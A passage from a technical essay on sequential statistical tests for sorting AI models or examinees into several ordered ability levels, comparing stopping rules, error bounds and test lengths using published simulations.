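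The theorem compares tests at the error rates they actually achieve, so an evaluator who wants to hit a target error rate exactly also needs to correct the thresholds. Overshoot makes the limit $1/K_{ij}$ on the error rate conservative, so Lorden's correction multiplies it by the average of $e^{-\text{overshoot}}$, with overshoot measured on the logarithmic scale. If that factor is 0.8, a target error rate of 1/40 requires a threshold of 32 instead of 40.

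A simpler formula gives the leading term of the average length, the part that dominates when error rates are very low. It uses the information distance between two hypotheses, also called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. For success rates $p$ and $q$ this is

$$D(p\,\|\,q)=p\ln\frac{p}{q}+(1-p)\ln\frac{1-p}{1-q},$$

the average amount by which one answer from a model at $p$ raises the log-likelihood ratio of $p$ over $q$. If α is the error rate and $p_i$ the success rate of level $i$, then

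$$\text{average length at level } i\;\approx\;\frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{\min_{j\ne i}D(p_i\,\|\,p_j)}.$$

The minimum in the formula corresponds to the level that is hardest to rule out. In the example, each answer from a high-level model adds an average of 0.193 to the log-likelihood ratio against the middle level and 0.832 to the ratio against the low level, so the test usually rules out the low level well before the middle one. With thresholds of 40, ln 40 = 3.69 replaces ln(1/α), and the formula gives 3.69/0.193, or about 19 items.

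For a middle-level model, the distance to either rival level is 0.223 and the formula gives 17 items, but accepting that level takes at least 18. The formula ignores that the test cannot end until two equally difficult comparisons have both finished. Chance fluctuations determine which one finishes last and by how much. These fluctuations grow roughly with the square root of the test length, so they shrink only slowly as a share of it.

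Nitinawarat and Veeravalli point out that the length of tests at level $i$ depends on how rarely the test wrongly places other models *in* level $i$, not on how rarely it misclassifies models *from* level $i$. They give a two-hypothesis example in which raising one threshold improves the ratio of accuracy to length under one hypothesis and worsens it under the other, so no test can be best by that measure. The dependence on wrong placements into a level explains why, in the 50%/80% example, a stricter limit on missed high-level models mainly lengthened the tests of models below the upper cut.

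### How close the simple rules come to the computed optimum

Novikov checked these approximations by exact computation for three success rates, 30%, 40% and 50%. The hypotheses are close together, so the tests are long. He first set every threshold to 2/α and compared the pairwise rule's true average length with the leading term:

| Limit on each level's error (α) | Model at 30%: formula / exact | Model at 40%: formula / exact | Model at 50%: formula / exact |
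|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 139 / 169 | 149 / 265 | 147 / 180 |
| 0.1% | 320 / 355 | 343 / 509 | 338 / 377 |
| 5 in a billion | 885 / 920 | 949 / 1,176 | 936 / 975 |

At a 5% error rate, the formula's predicted number of items is about 20% too low for the outer levels, and a model at the middle level needs 78% more items than predicted. Even at five errors in a billion, the middle level needs 24% more. The formula is useful for seeing which competing level matters most, but it is too inaccurate for planning how many items to use.

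The actual error rates in the first row were 1.3%, 4.5% and 1.5%. The rates for the outer levels were well below the 5% limit partly because each outer level has only one close alternative. Also, a test that accepts the middle level must wait for the slower of its two comparisons, by which time the other ratio is often well past the threshold. Equal thresholds therefore make the test more accurate at the outer levels than the limit requires.

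Novikov then adjusted the thresholds until all three error rates were as close as possible to 5%, and compared the result with the best possible test when the three levels are weighted equally. To find that test, he assigned each kind of error a penalty, measured in items, and worked backwards from a maximum test length. At the last item, the computer finds the decision with the lowest average penalty for every possible number of successes. One item earlier, it compares the average penalty for deciding immediately with one item plus the average total of later items and penalties. It repeats this step back to the start. Novikov then changed the penalties until the error rates matched the targets.

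| Test | Model at 30% | Model at 40% | Model at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise rule, all thresholds 40 | 169 items | 265 items | 180 items |
| Pairwise rule, adjusted thresholds | 153 items | 189 items | 163 items |
| Computed optimum | 161 items | 189 items | 157 items |

Averaged over the three levels, the number of items the adjusted pairwise rule needs differs from the optimum by less than 0.3% at all eight error rates that Novikov tried, from 10% down to 0.05%. In a few cases the pairwise rule needs slightly fewer items than the optimum, which is possible only because success counts are whole numbers and the error rates could not match exactly.

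Adjusting the thresholds shortens the test far more than replacing the stopping rule does. The average test becomes about 18% shorter and the test of a middle-level model 29% shorter, but the outer error rates rise to the permitted 5%. The adjusted thresholds require a level to beat the middle one by a factor of about 35, but the outer ones by only 11 or 12. An evaluator with a limited budget should simulate the test and lower any thresholds that are stricter than necessary before looking for a better stopping rule.

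The choice of rule matters more when the evaluator cares about test length at one level far more than at the others. Novikov constructed such a case by putting 98% of the weight on the 50% hypothesis and 1% on each of the others. At equal error rates (0.5%, 8.9% and 6.8%), the results were:

| Test | Model at 30% | Model at 40% | Model at 50% | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed optimum | 320 items | 259 items | 101 items | 105 items |
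| Pairwise rule | 140 items | 239 items | 134 items | 135 items |

The pairwise rule needs 29% more items than the optimum on the weighted average. The optimum saves items by more than doubling the length of the test for a 30% model, which hardly affects the average because such models are so rare. An evaluator who tests a long series of very similar models might accept that trade, but one who tests a handful of unfamiliar models probably shouldn't.

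The same figures suggest why Wald's optimality result has no counterpart for three hypotheses. A test that was best at every level would need at most 140, 239 and 101 items, a weighted average of about 103. The test that minimises this average needs 105, so no test can be best at every level if the error rates match exactly. Novikov does not claim this as a proof, because an exact match is hard to achieve with whole-number success counts.

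The backward calculation is easy here because the number of items and the number of successes describe the whole state of the test. Items with many different discriminations produce far more possible scores. In *A class of sequential multi-hypothesis tests*, Novikov (2024) therefore proposes a simpler rule that ignores possible future results. The test stops once the expected loss from deciding immediately is no more than the loss assigned to using one more item. With two hypotheses, this rule reproduces Wald's test. If all errors carry the same loss, it is the posterior-threshold rule, because the expected loss then depends only on the probability that the leading level is wrong. For right-or-wrong observations, Novikov reports that the rule is more than 99.3% as efficient as the optimal test.

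All these comparisons measure length at the hypothesised success rates, but most real models lie in between. For hypotheses of 30%, 50% and 70%, Novikov (2023) also computed a test that keeps the highest average length across that range as low as possible. This test is longest for models at about 40% and 60%, where it averages 56.2 items, and it never uses more than 160. The test that is optimal for equal weights on the three hypotheses has nearly the same error rates, but its highest average is 60.2 items. An evaluator worried about borderline models can therefore save about 7% of the items, less than the 10% Novikov mentions.

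### Ranges of ability and dependent answers

A level is a range of abilities, so a test designed for three representative points does not limit the errors for everything else in the range. Tartakovsky (2024), in *Nearly Optimum Properties of Certain Multi-Decision Sequential Rules*, extends the pairwise rule to ranges separated by indifference zones. After each answer, the evaluator calculates one ratio for each level $j$:

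$$\Lambda_j(n)=\frac{\text{average probability of the answers over all abilities}}{\text{highest probability of the answers at any ability in level } j}$$

The evaluator fixes the weights for the average in the numerator in advance. A large ratio means even the best-fitting ability in level $j$ explains the answers poorly, so the evaluator can rule that level out. Testing stops when $\Lambda_j$ has reached its threshold for every level except one, and the evaluator assigns the model to the remaining level.

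If the threshold is $K$, a model anywhere in level $j$ has at most a $1/K$ chance of ending up in a given wrong level. This is because the denominator is at least as large as the probability of the answers at the model's true ability, so $\Lambda_j$ can't exceed the ratio of the average to that probability. That ratio has a mean of 1 at every stage, so it has at most a $1/K$ chance of ever reaching $K$. The argument fails for the generalized likelihood ratio, which also uses the best-fitting ability in the numerator, because the numerator is then no longer a probability distribution. Tartakovsky also gives an adaptive version with the same error limit, which predicts each answer from an ability estimate based only on earlier answers.

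The cuts are again at 50% and 80%, with zones from 45% to 55% and from 75% to 85%, and all success rates from 0 to 1 have equal weight. If a model solves 4 of its first 20 items, Tartakovsky's ratio is 38 for the middle level, whose best-fitting rate is 55%, and hundreds of millions for the high level. Both ratios exceed the thresholds of 20, which limit each error to 5%, so the model goes into the low level. The paired-test rule would continue, because its lower test requires failures to lead successes by 15, and they lead by only 12. Tartakovsky's ratio decides sooner here because it uses the fact that the observed rate of 20% is far below both 45% and 55%, the only rates the lower test compares.

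Tartakovsky proves that the average test length is optimal to first order, meaning that its ratio to the shortest possible average tends to one as error rates shrink. The result holds at every ability, including those inside the indifference zones, even when the permitted error rates differ by orders of magnitude. For independent answers to equally hard items, the leading term has the same form as before, except that the distance is now measured from the model's true success rate to the nearest rate in a competing level. For a model with a 30% success rate, this gives 24 items at error rates of 5%, compared with 38 for the paired-test rule. Averaging over abilities requires some extra evidence, so the real saving is smaller.

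The comparison reverses near a cut. For a model at exactly 50%, the leading term is 596 items, while the paired-test rule needs about 225. The theorem still holds, because it describes only the limit of very low error rates. At the cut, the paired-test rule's length grows with the square of ln(1/α) and the leading term grows only in proportion to ln(1/α), so the leading term is eventually smaller. The two are equal at an error rate of about 3 in 10,000, where both are roughly 1,600 items. Asymptotic optimality is therefore no reason to prefer Tartakovsky's test for borderline models when the bank has only a few hundred items.

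The extension to dependent data may be more useful. Answers need not be independent or follow the same distribution if the evidence against each wrong hypothesis accumulates at a steady positive rate and late departures from that rate are sufficiently rare. A bank with a stable mix of easy and hard items or groups of questions that share a text could meet this condition. The evaluator still needs a correct formula for the probability of each answer given the earlier ones, because the error limits depend on these probabilities. The optimality is also weaker than in Lorden's theorem, since a long test can use dozens more items than the optimum even when the ratio of the two lengths is close to one.

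### Why ordered levels need few comparisons

With five levels, Armitage's rule makes ten comparisons and the paired-test rule makes four. When the levels lie on a single ability scale, most of the additional comparisons don't affect the result. Under the 2PL, the log-likelihood of a set of answers is a concave function of ability, θ. If the log-likelihood is higher at the high level than at the middle one, it must rise at least as steeply between the low and middle levels. Its total rise from the low level to the high one is therefore larger than its rise from the middle to the high, and at least twice as large if the three levels are equally spaced.

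With a threshold of 40 between neighbouring levels, a verdict that skips a level requires a likelihood ratio of at least 40² = 1,600. In the example with success rates of 20%, 50% and 80%, the required ratio is higher. The shortest sequence of results that leads to a high classification is eight straight successes, which favour the high level over the low level by 65,536 to 1, and every other such sequence gives a larger ratio. A 20% model therefore has less than one chance in 65,000 of being classified as high, even though the test sets no separate threshold for the low and high levels. Adding one would change the test only if the evaluator wanted even stronger protection against skipping a level.

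Without the redundant comparisons, Armitage's rule looks much like the paired-test rule, with two differences. First, Armitage's rule does not keep earlier verdicts. The chosen level must be ahead of both neighbours at the same moment, so testing of a middle-level model may continue because an earlier verdict no longer holds. Second, its hypotheses are representative rates for each level, which determine the cuts between levels. Rates of 20%, 50% and 80% imply cuts at about 34% and 66%, where the evidence favours neither neighbour on average. An evaluator who has already set cuts at 50% and 80% would have to search for representative rates that reproduce them, and would still have no error limit for a model just outside an indifference zone. The paired-test rule avoids both problems because it uses the edges of those zones as its hypotheses.

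Armitage's full matrix is more useful when the categories have no order. An evaluator might want to distinguish models that can find software faults but not repair them from models that can repair faults but not find them. Neither group ranks above the other, so a series of cuts along one scale can't separate them, and ruling out one category guarantees nothing about the rest.

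## How errors and test length grow with the number of levels

A test with two levels can make two kinds of error, while a test with nine can make 72, because it can mistake any of the nine levels for any of the other eight. If the nine levels divide up the same scale, the cuts between them are also closer together, which can lengthen the test much more than the extra kinds of error do. With error rates of 5%, guarding against the extra errors on an ordered scale takes at most about a quarter more items, while the closer cuts can make the test 20 times as long.

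### Adding up the possible errors

Let $P_j(i)$ be the chance that a model from level $j$ ends up in level $i$. If this chance is at most ε for every wrong level, then

$$P_j(\text{error})=\sum_{i\ne j}P_j(i)\;\le\;(M-1)\,\varepsilon$$

This is the union bound, and it holds for any test and any kind of category. To keep the total at or below α, the evaluator limits the chance of choosing each wrong level to α/(M − 1), which is why Armitage's rule uses thresholds of (M − 1)/α. With nine levels and a 5% limit on the total, the limit for each wrong level is 0.625%.

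The sum is exact because a test ends in only one level. The bound is loose because it allows the same chance of error for every wrong level, even one six levels away. That may be reasonable for unordered categories, but it is wasteful on an ordered scale.

### Why only the neighbouring cuts matter

Suppose the evaluator runs one SPRT per cut, and the model belongs to level $k$, between cut $k-1$ and cut $k$. To over-classify the model by one level, the test at cut $k$ must end "above". To over-classify it by three levels, the tests at cuts $k$, $k+1$ and $k+2$ must all end "above". Every over-classification therefore includes the same mistake at cut $k$, and every under-classification includes a wrong "below" at cut $k-1$:

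$$P(\text{over-classified})=P(\text{above at cut }k)\le\alpha,\qquad P(\text{under-classified})=P(\text{below at cut }k-1)\le\beta$$

The total chance of error is therefore at most α + β for any number of levels, not just three. For a model in the middle of five levels, with all error rates at 5%, this limit is 10%, while the union bound gives 20%. Setting every error rate to 2.5% lowers the limit to 5%, whether there are five levels or 50.

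Gandy, Hahn and Ding (2017) proved a version of this for a different problem in *Implementing Monte Carlo Tests with P-value Buckets*. Some statistical tests have p-values that can only be estimated by simulation, and researchers want to know whether the p-value is below 0.1%, 1% or 5%. Each simulated data set counts as a success if it is at least as extreme as the real one, so the p-value is an unknown success rate to be placed in one of four ordered levels. The proof relies on the same ordering of boundaries that keeps paired-test verdicts from contradicting each other. By the time the test at a high cut ends "above", every lower test has ended "above" too.

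The argument needs three conditions:

- All the tests use the same score, and after every item both boundaries rise from cut to cut. For their own boundaries, Gandy and colleagues prove that this holds once the test is long enough, and they check the early items by computation.
- Each test keeps its error rate at every ability beyond its indifference zone, not just at the edge. Under the 2PL it does, because a model further from the cut is less likely to get the wrong verdict.
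- Every test reaches its own verdict. If the items run out and the evaluator forces a decision, α and β no longer limit the error.

For a model inside an indifference zone, only errors at the next cut on each side count. The errors are nested for every possible sequence of answers, so the nesting does not require independent answers. However, α and β still depend on a correct formula.

### Stopping when an interval fits inside one level

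A confidence interval can also limit the total error. An ordinary 95% interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value when the sample size is chosen in advance. *CELEUS* (2026), which presents a method for evaluating language models, explains that this guarantee fails if the evaluator recalculates the interval after every item and stops when it looks convincing. With normally distributed data, a 95% interval recalculated after each of the first 100 measurements has about a 37% chance of excluding the true mean at least once.

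A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with a 95% chance that *all* of them contain the true value. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) describes a general way to construct one. For every candidate value, the evaluator keeps a running product that measures the evidence against it. The product starts at 1 and, if the candidate is the true value, is not expected to grow. By Ville's inequality, the true value's product then has a probability of at most α of ever reaching 1/α. The interval after each question contains every candidate whose product is still below 1/α. The guarantee holds even if earlier answers determine which question comes next.

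To classify a model, the evaluator stops as soon as the interval fits inside one level and chooses that level. The choice can be wrong only if this last interval misses the true ability. The probability that any of the intervals misses it is at most α, so the probability of a wrong classification is also at most α, regardless of the number of levels.

In the earlier example with cuts at 50% and 80%, a model had solved 4 of its first 20 items. One formula, which Gandy and colleagues take from Robbins, keeps every success rate $p$ for which

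$$(n+1)\binom{n}{s}p^s(1-p)^{n-s}>\alpha,$$

where $s$ is the number of successes in $n$ items. At α = 5%, the interval runs from 3% to 53%. It contains the cut at 50%, but the evaluator accepts either classification between 45% and 55%, so the low level effectively extends up to 55%. The interval fits inside that range, and the test places the model in the low level. Tartakovsky's test with equal weights reached the same verdict, and for the same reason. Its ratio for a given success rate is one over the left-hand side of this formula, so a rate drops out of the interval when its ratio reaches 20. Hence a threshold of 20 limits the total error of that test to 5%, not just the error for each wrong level, because any wrong verdict requires ruling out the true level.

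Gandy and colleagues prove that the levels must overlap at each cut for a rule to have both a limit on its error and a finite average length at every success rate. If they do overlap, some rule even has a fixed maximum length. According to *A simple method for implementing Monte Carlo tests* (2016), a test with a maximum length but no indifference zone cannot guarantee a limit on its error at all success rates, even with a single cut.

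Evaluators can also report the overlap. Gandy and colleagues add a narrow interval around each cut and give it a separate verdict, such as "significant at 5%, possibly at 1%". In their calculations, these in-between verdicts were common only for a narrow range of true values. A safety evaluator could report "level 2, possibly level 3" and apply the safeguards for level 3.

Paulson raised the related problem of choosing a level and giving a confidence interval of a specified width at the same time. A confidence sequence solves this problem if the evaluator keeps testing until the interval is also narrow enough.

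Confidence sequences need not rely on the 2PL. *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (Howard, Ramdas and colleagues, 2018) generalises the SPRT to settings where the distribution of the observations is unknown. An evaluator using such a sequence would have to state the cuts as average scores on a defined set of items, because θ has no meaning without a formula linking it to the answers.

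The Robbins intervals are convenient but need more data than a separate test at each cut. In Gandy and colleagues' problem with three cuts, when all p-values were equally likely, the intervals needed 2,228 simulated data sets on average and the separate tests needed 1,853. No rule could have averaged fewer than 975. In two cases with more small p-values, the separate tests needed 18% and 23% fewer data sets than the intervals. The separate tests also produce a confidence sequence, because each verdict excludes all abilities on one side of its cut.

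A confidence sequence also remains valid after the item bank runs out, when the evaluator no longer needs it. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) describes narrower intervals that drop this part of the guarantee. They are valid between a starting point and a fixed multiple of it, and the guarantee is approximate but improves with a later starting point. If a test may stop anywhere between item 30 and item 300, one version of the interval extends about 2.8 standard errors on either side of the estimate, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary interval. The freedom to stop early therefore roughly doubles the number of items needed for a given width.

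### How closer cuts lengthen the test

Suppose a model is a distance $d$ above the nearest cut, whose indifference zone extends δ on either side. Each answer raises the log-likelihood ratio by an average of $D(\theta\,\|\,\theta_1)-D(\theta\,\|\,\theta_2)$, the difference between the model's information distances to the two edges of the zone. For nearby abilities, the information distance is about half the Fisher information $I$ times the squared gap. The lower edge is $d+\delta$ away and the upper edge is $d-\delta$ away, so the average gain per item is

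$$\tfrac12 I\left[(d+\delta)^2-(d-\delta)^2\right]=2\delta d I$$

If α and β are equal, the total must reach $\ln((1-\alpha)/\alpha)$, which takes about

$$n\approx\frac{\ln\big((1-\alpha)/\alpha\big)}{2\,\delta\,d\,I}\ \text{items}$$

Consider a scale 4 logits long. A logit is one unit of θ when $a=1$, and moving up by one logit multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. The evaluator divides the scale into M equal levels and makes δ a quarter of a level's width. Each item has $I=0.25$, the most an item with $a=1$ can provide, and α is 5%. A model in the middle of its level is half a level's width from the nearest cut, so $d=2/M$ and $\delta=1/M$. The formula then reduces to $n\approx 2.94\,M^2$:

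| Levels | Distance to nearest cut, d | Half-width of zone, δ | Items at α = 5% | Items if α is divided by M − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 26 | 33 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 74 | 109 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.11 | 238 | 411 |

When the number of levels rises from two to nine, the closer cuts alone make the test about 20 times as long. Dividing α by eight to satisfy the union bound adds only another 72%, because test length depends on the logarithm of the error rate. But halving α and β at every cut is enough to keep the total error at 5%, and it lengthens the test by 24% at any number of levels.

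In this example, the evaluator hardly needs any correction. When α is 5%, a model at distance $d$ from a cut has a probability of about $1/(1+19^{d/\delta})$ of getting the wrong verdict there. For a model at the edge of a zone, this probability is 5% at the nearer cut and only 0.015% at the other end of the level, 3δ away. A model in the middle of its level has an error probability of about 0.3% at each neighbouring cut. The total therefore barely exceeds 5% anywhere outside the zones, whether there are three levels or nine.

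The quadratic growth also applies to rules other than the paired-test rule. Gandy and colleagues derived a minimum average length for any rule that keeps its total error below a given limit. This minimum depends on the distance between the model's ability and the nearest ability that would make its classification wrong. With equally hard items and a 5% limit, the mid-level models in the table need on average at least 21 items for three levels, 59 for five and 191 for nine. A better stopping rule could save some items at nine levels, but the test would still be much longer than one with three levels.

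### Keeping the indifference zone fixed

Narrowing the zones contributes one of the two factors of M in the quadratic growth. If the evaluator instead fixes δ in advance, based on how large a misplacement matters, only $d$ shrinks as levels are added, and the length grows in proportion to M. The next table compares narrowing δ with fixing it at 0.11 logits, the value for nine levels in the first table. For a model exactly at a cut, the total drifts in neither direction, and the average length is $[\ln((1-\alpha)/\alpha)]^2/(4\delta^2I)$.

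| Levels | δ a quarter of a level: mid-level model | δ a quarter of a level: model at a cut | Fixed δ: mid-level model | Fixed δ: model at a cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 items | 35 items | 53 items | 702 items |
| 3 | 26 items | 78 items | 79 items | 702 items |
| 5 | 74 items | 217 items | 132 items | 702 items |
| 9 | 238 items | 702 items | 238 items | 702 items |

If the zone around each cut has a fixed width, adding levels does not lengthen the test for a model exactly at a cut, but more models fall near a cut. The zones then cover about 6% of the scale with two levels and 44% with nine. If δ is instead a quarter of a level, they cover 25% with two levels and the same 44% with nine. The nine-level test therefore doesn't guarantee which of two neighbouring levels a model will get across almost half the scale. An evaluator could extend the guarantee by narrowing the zones, but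 halving δ in the nine-level test without moving the cuts would double the test length for mid-level models and quadruple it for models at a cut.

### Adding a distant cut

A new cut far from the model adds almost nothing to the average test length. Suppose the model is 0.5 logits from the nearest cut, and the evaluator adds another cut 3 logits away with a zone of the same width. According to the formula, the test at the new cut needs only a sixth as many items as the test at the nearest cut. Both tests use the same answers, so the one at the new cut normally ends first and the average length barely changes. An evaluator who adds a "very high" level to an assessment of mostly weak models therefore lengthens it only for the few strong ones.

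For very low error rates, Tartakovsky extends the earlier formula for average length to error limits that differ from level to level. The average length is then the largest value of $\ln(1/\alpha_j)$ divided by the information distance to level $j$, taken over all wrong levels $j$, where $\alpha_j$ limits the chance of placing a model from level $j$ in the chosen one. A distant level can therefore have a far stricter error limit without lengthening the test. For a mid-level model in the first table, the nearest ability in the neighbouring level, beyond the zone, is 0.75 of a level's width away. The nearest ability two levels away is at 1.75 widths, and its information distance is 5.4 times as large. If the limit for the neighbouring level is 5%, the limit for the level beyond it can be as low as one in 12 million before the test gets longer.

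### What the length formula leaves out

The formula covers only one cut, so it leaves out the wait for the slower of two tests. For a mid-level model in the example, this wait makes the average test about 41% longer if evidence accumulates continuously. With the wait included, the averages are 37, 104 and 337 items for three, five and nine levels. When there are only two levels, neither has a second neighbour, so there is no such wait. Adding a third level therefore roughly triples the average length, from 12 items to 37, while the formula gives little more than a doubling.

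The simulation by Simons shows a similar gap. For an outer level, a calculation from one cut gives at least 8.8 observations, and the simulated average was 10.4. Overshoot accounts for this modest excess. For the middle level, the one-cut figure is little more than half the simulated average, and most of the excess must come from having a second neighbouring level. Overshoot matters less with many levels, because each answer moves the total less when the zones are narrower.

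The formula also assumes that information is constant between the model and the cut, which works for short distances but fails for long ones. In the first SPRT example, with $a=2$, $b=0$ and δ = 0.5, the formula gives 2.9 items for a model one unit above the cut and 1.5 for one two units above, but the exact averages are 3.9 and 3.1. If all items have $a=1$ and match the model's ability, the test at the distant cut, 3 logits away, would need about a quarter as many items as the test at the nearer cut, rather than a sixth, and would still normally finish first.

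Test length also varies widely around its average. In the example, the standard deviation is about 58% of the mean, which is 139 items for the nine-level test with its mean of 238. With a bank of 300 items, many nine-level tests would end in a forced decision, even for models in the middle of a level.

Better items shorten the test more than any adjustment to the error rates. If items are well matched to the model, raising $a$ from 1 to 2 cuts the average test length for a mid-level model on nine levels from 337 items to about 84. An item with $a=1$ that is two logits too easy or too hard for the model provides only 42% of the maximum information, so a test of such items would take about 2.4 times as long.

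## Test length and accuracy with two, three and four categories

In simulated tests, moving from one cut to two roughly doubles the share of examinees placed in the wrong category. The effect on test length varies far more, from under a tenth more items to nearly four times as many. One reason is that practical tests have a maximum length, at which they must classify the examinee even if the evidence is weak, so part of the effect of an extra cut is more errors instead of more items.

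Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulations of school and personality tests. In most, a computer generates the answers, so the researcher knows each examinee's true level and can count classification errors. A few use answers from real people, whose true level nobody knows.

### A second cut on the same item bank

Eggen ran a two-cut version of his one-cut simulation with the same bank of 250 mathematics items. In both versions, he drew 5,000 abilities from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.294 and a standard deviation of 0.522, the values estimated for real students, and generated each answer from the 2PL model. Every test began with three fairly easy items. With two cuts, he used the paired-test rule. The table compares the results at error rates of 5%. Its last two rows follow from the ability distribution.

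| | One cut | Two cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Cut scores | 0.10 | −0.13 and 0.33 |
| Zone on either side of each cut | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Average test length | 15.4 items | 16.8 items |
| Correct classifications | 95.2% | 90.1% |
| Examinees inside a zone | 23% | 34% |
| Correct if everyone got the most common level | 64% | 47% |

The two-cut test was only 1.4 items longer than the one-cut test, but the tests differed in more than the number of cuts. The two-cut test had narrower zones, which make a test longer. According to Eggen's 1998 report, he also halved the two error rates for the middle level, to 2.5%, so that all three levels would have about the same chance of error.

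The maximum length probably differed too, and this difference has the opposite effect. Eggen's 2008 article gives a limit of 25 items for both tests, while the 1998 report of the same simulations gives 40 items with one cut and 25 with two. The results fit the 1998 account better. In the narrowest zone, 0.11, the one-cut test averaged 23.2 items. With a limit of 25, an average that high would require nearly every test to run to the end, even for examinees far from the cut.

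The average lengths of the one-cut tests were almost exactly inversely proportional to the width of the zone. On that pattern, a one-cut test with zones of 0.13 would take 18 or 19 items, more than the two-cut test took. A second cut can't make classification easier, so the lower limit is probably masking the extra items that the second cut requires.

The fall in accuracy is better established. Wouda and Eggen used zones of 0.1 in both problems on the same bank and found accuracies of about 95% with one cut and 91% with two. Item selection doesn't explain the fall either. The two-cut result in the table comes from the best of several selection methods, but the method used in the one-cut test gave almost the same result with two cuts, 16.7 items and 89.9% correct.

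Raising the nominal error rates to 10% shortened the two-cut test from an average of 16.8 items to 14.2 and lowered accuracy only from 90.1% to 89.4%. With 5,000 examinees, chance alone could produce that difference in accuracy.

### Why one classification in ten was wrong

Eggen's accuracy of 90.1% includes examinees inside an indifference zone and tests that end in a forced decision. The test's design error rates of 5% or less don't cover either group, so an accuracy below 95% doesn't necessarily mean the test failed.

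A rough calculation separates the two causes. In an SPRT with error rates of 5% and no maximum length, the chance of a wrong verdict averages about 22% across the zone. With one cut, the 23% of examinees in the zone contribute 4.9 percentage points of error and those outside it add about 0.4. The total is 5.3%, compared with 4.8% in the simulation.

With two cuts, 34% of examinees are in a zone. They contribute 7.4 percentage points to the misclassification rate and the others about 0.6, for a total of 8.0%. Eggen's stricter error rates for the middle level should lower this slightly, but the rate in the simulation was 9.9%. The 25-item limit probably accounts for most of the gap, because it forces decisions on the examinees who are hardest to classify.

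So most of the errors would remain even with an unlimited bank. To remove them, the test designer would have to narrow the zones, which lengthens the test, or move the cuts to where there are fewer examinees. Moving the cuts would have been hard to justify here because they had a practical meaning. Content specialists had sorted the items into three course levels, and each cut marked the ability at which a student has a 70% chance of solving an item of average difficulty for the level below.

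### From two categories to four

In *Investigation of Classification Accuracy, Test Length and Measurement Precision*, Demir and Atar (2021) varied the number of cuts and held the zone width and maximum length constant. They generated a bank of 500 items and 5,000 examinees with a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and repeated the simulation 30 times. Each test had between 10 and 70 items. The SPRT used zones of 0.20 on either side of every cut. A second rule stopped the test when a 90% confidence interval around the ability estimate no longer contained a cut.

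| Categories | Cut scores | Examinees inside a zone | SPRT | Interval rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.00 | 16% | 24.7 items, 94% correct | 11.3 items, 89% correct |
| 3 | −0.29, 0.31 | 30% | 34.1 items, 88% correct | 12.5 items, 79% correct |
| 4 | −0.47, −0.01, 0.48 | 44% | 41.3 items, 82% correct | 13.8 items, 71% correct |

Under the SPRT, adding a third category lengthened the test by 38%, and adding a fourth lengthened it by a further 21%. The error rate rose from 6% with two categories to 12% with three and 18% with four. This rise is consistent with the mathematical result that an examinee outside the zones has the same error limit however many levels there are, because each added cut put another 14% to 16% of examinees inside a zone.

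The ability estimates became more precise as categories were added, because the tests were longer. Under the SPRT, their typical error fell from 0.35 with two categories to 0.29 with four. Classification mistakes still increased, because sorting examinees into four categories is harder than sorting them into two.

The spacing of the cuts made classification harder than the number of categories alone would have. Demir and Atar divided the examinees into equal groups and then set each cut at 70% of the highest ability in the group below it, which pulls the cuts towards the average. With four categories, the two middle levels are each less than half a standard deviation wide and lie where examinees are most concentrated. Cuts spaced further apart would probably have caused fewer errors.

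The interval rule's results are harder to interpret. With one cut, the rule used an average of only 1.3 items more than the ten-item minimum. Yet 16% of examinees are within 0.2 of the cut, and a 90% interval would normally need dozens of items to exclude a cut that close. In Eggen's one-cut simulation, a similar rule needed about as many items as the SPRT for about the same accuracy. The SPRT column is therefore the safer guide to the effect of adding a cut.

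Demir and Atar also imposed two restrictions common in large testing programmes. Four content areas had to supply 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the items, and no item was supposed to go to more than 20% of examinees, to keep questions from leaking. Under one strict combination of these rules, the two-category SPRT lengthened from 24.7 to 30.8 items and lost one percentage point of accuracy, while the four-category test lengthened from 41.3 to 49.0 items and lost five points. Tests with several cuts depend more on having the right item available, and a limit on reuse often makes that item unavailable.

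*Multiple-Category Classification Using a Sequential Probability Ratio Test* (Spray, 1993) reports an earlier simulation with more than one cut. It used a different rule, Armitage's pairwise rule, and a pool of 200 calibrated items. Spray concluded that the method controls error rates adequately as long as there are not too many cuts.

The size of the pool may explain that proviso, because closer cuts lengthen the test and 200 items may run out before a decision is reached. The rule's extra comparisons are an unlikely reason, since most of them never affect the result on an ordered scale. Eggen writes that the paired-test rule performs as well as the pairwise rule, so the paired-test rule would probably run into the same limit.

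### The same test in different populations

Accuracy also depends heavily on who takes the test. *Polytomous adaptive classification testing* (Gnambs and Batinic, 2011) simulated tests with three personality questionnaires, which measured conscientiousness (12 items), opinion leadership (20 items) and achievement motivation (29 items). Respondents answer each item on a five-point scale, so one answer carries more information than a right-or-wrong answer would. The three-group test had cuts at the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the two-group test used only the lower cut.

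The first experiment used 2,000 simulated respondents at each of 21 evenly spaced points from −4 to 4 on the ability scale. On the achievement motivation questionnaire, 97% of two-group classifications and 95% of three-group classifications were correct. The second experiment used 50,000 simulated respondents drawn from the distribution estimated for real people. Accuracy on the same questionnaire was about 92% with two groups and 83% with three.

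The first experiment includes many extreme respondents, whom almost any test can classify, while real people cluster near the middle of the scale, closer to the cuts. Accuracy near a cut dropped to about 74% on the two longer questionnaires and 60% on the shortest. An accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how abilities are distributed. A developer whose recent models all score close to a cut should expect much lower accuracy than a simulation with evenly spread abilities would suggest.

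Three-group tests needed about 40% to 50% more items than two-group tests, close to Demir and Atar's increase. The shortest questionnaire was too short for such an increase under the SPRT because even its two-group tests used an average of 10.2 of the 12 items, and nearly 60% of them used all 12. The longer questionnaires had more items to spare, as their two-group tests saved about 9 items out of 20 and 12 out of 29. Gnambs and Batinic also cite an earlier simulation, with a pool of 60 invented items, in which three groups required nearly four times as many items as two. This wide range suggests that the increase depends on the item bank, the cuts and the maximum length, and that no general multiplier exists.

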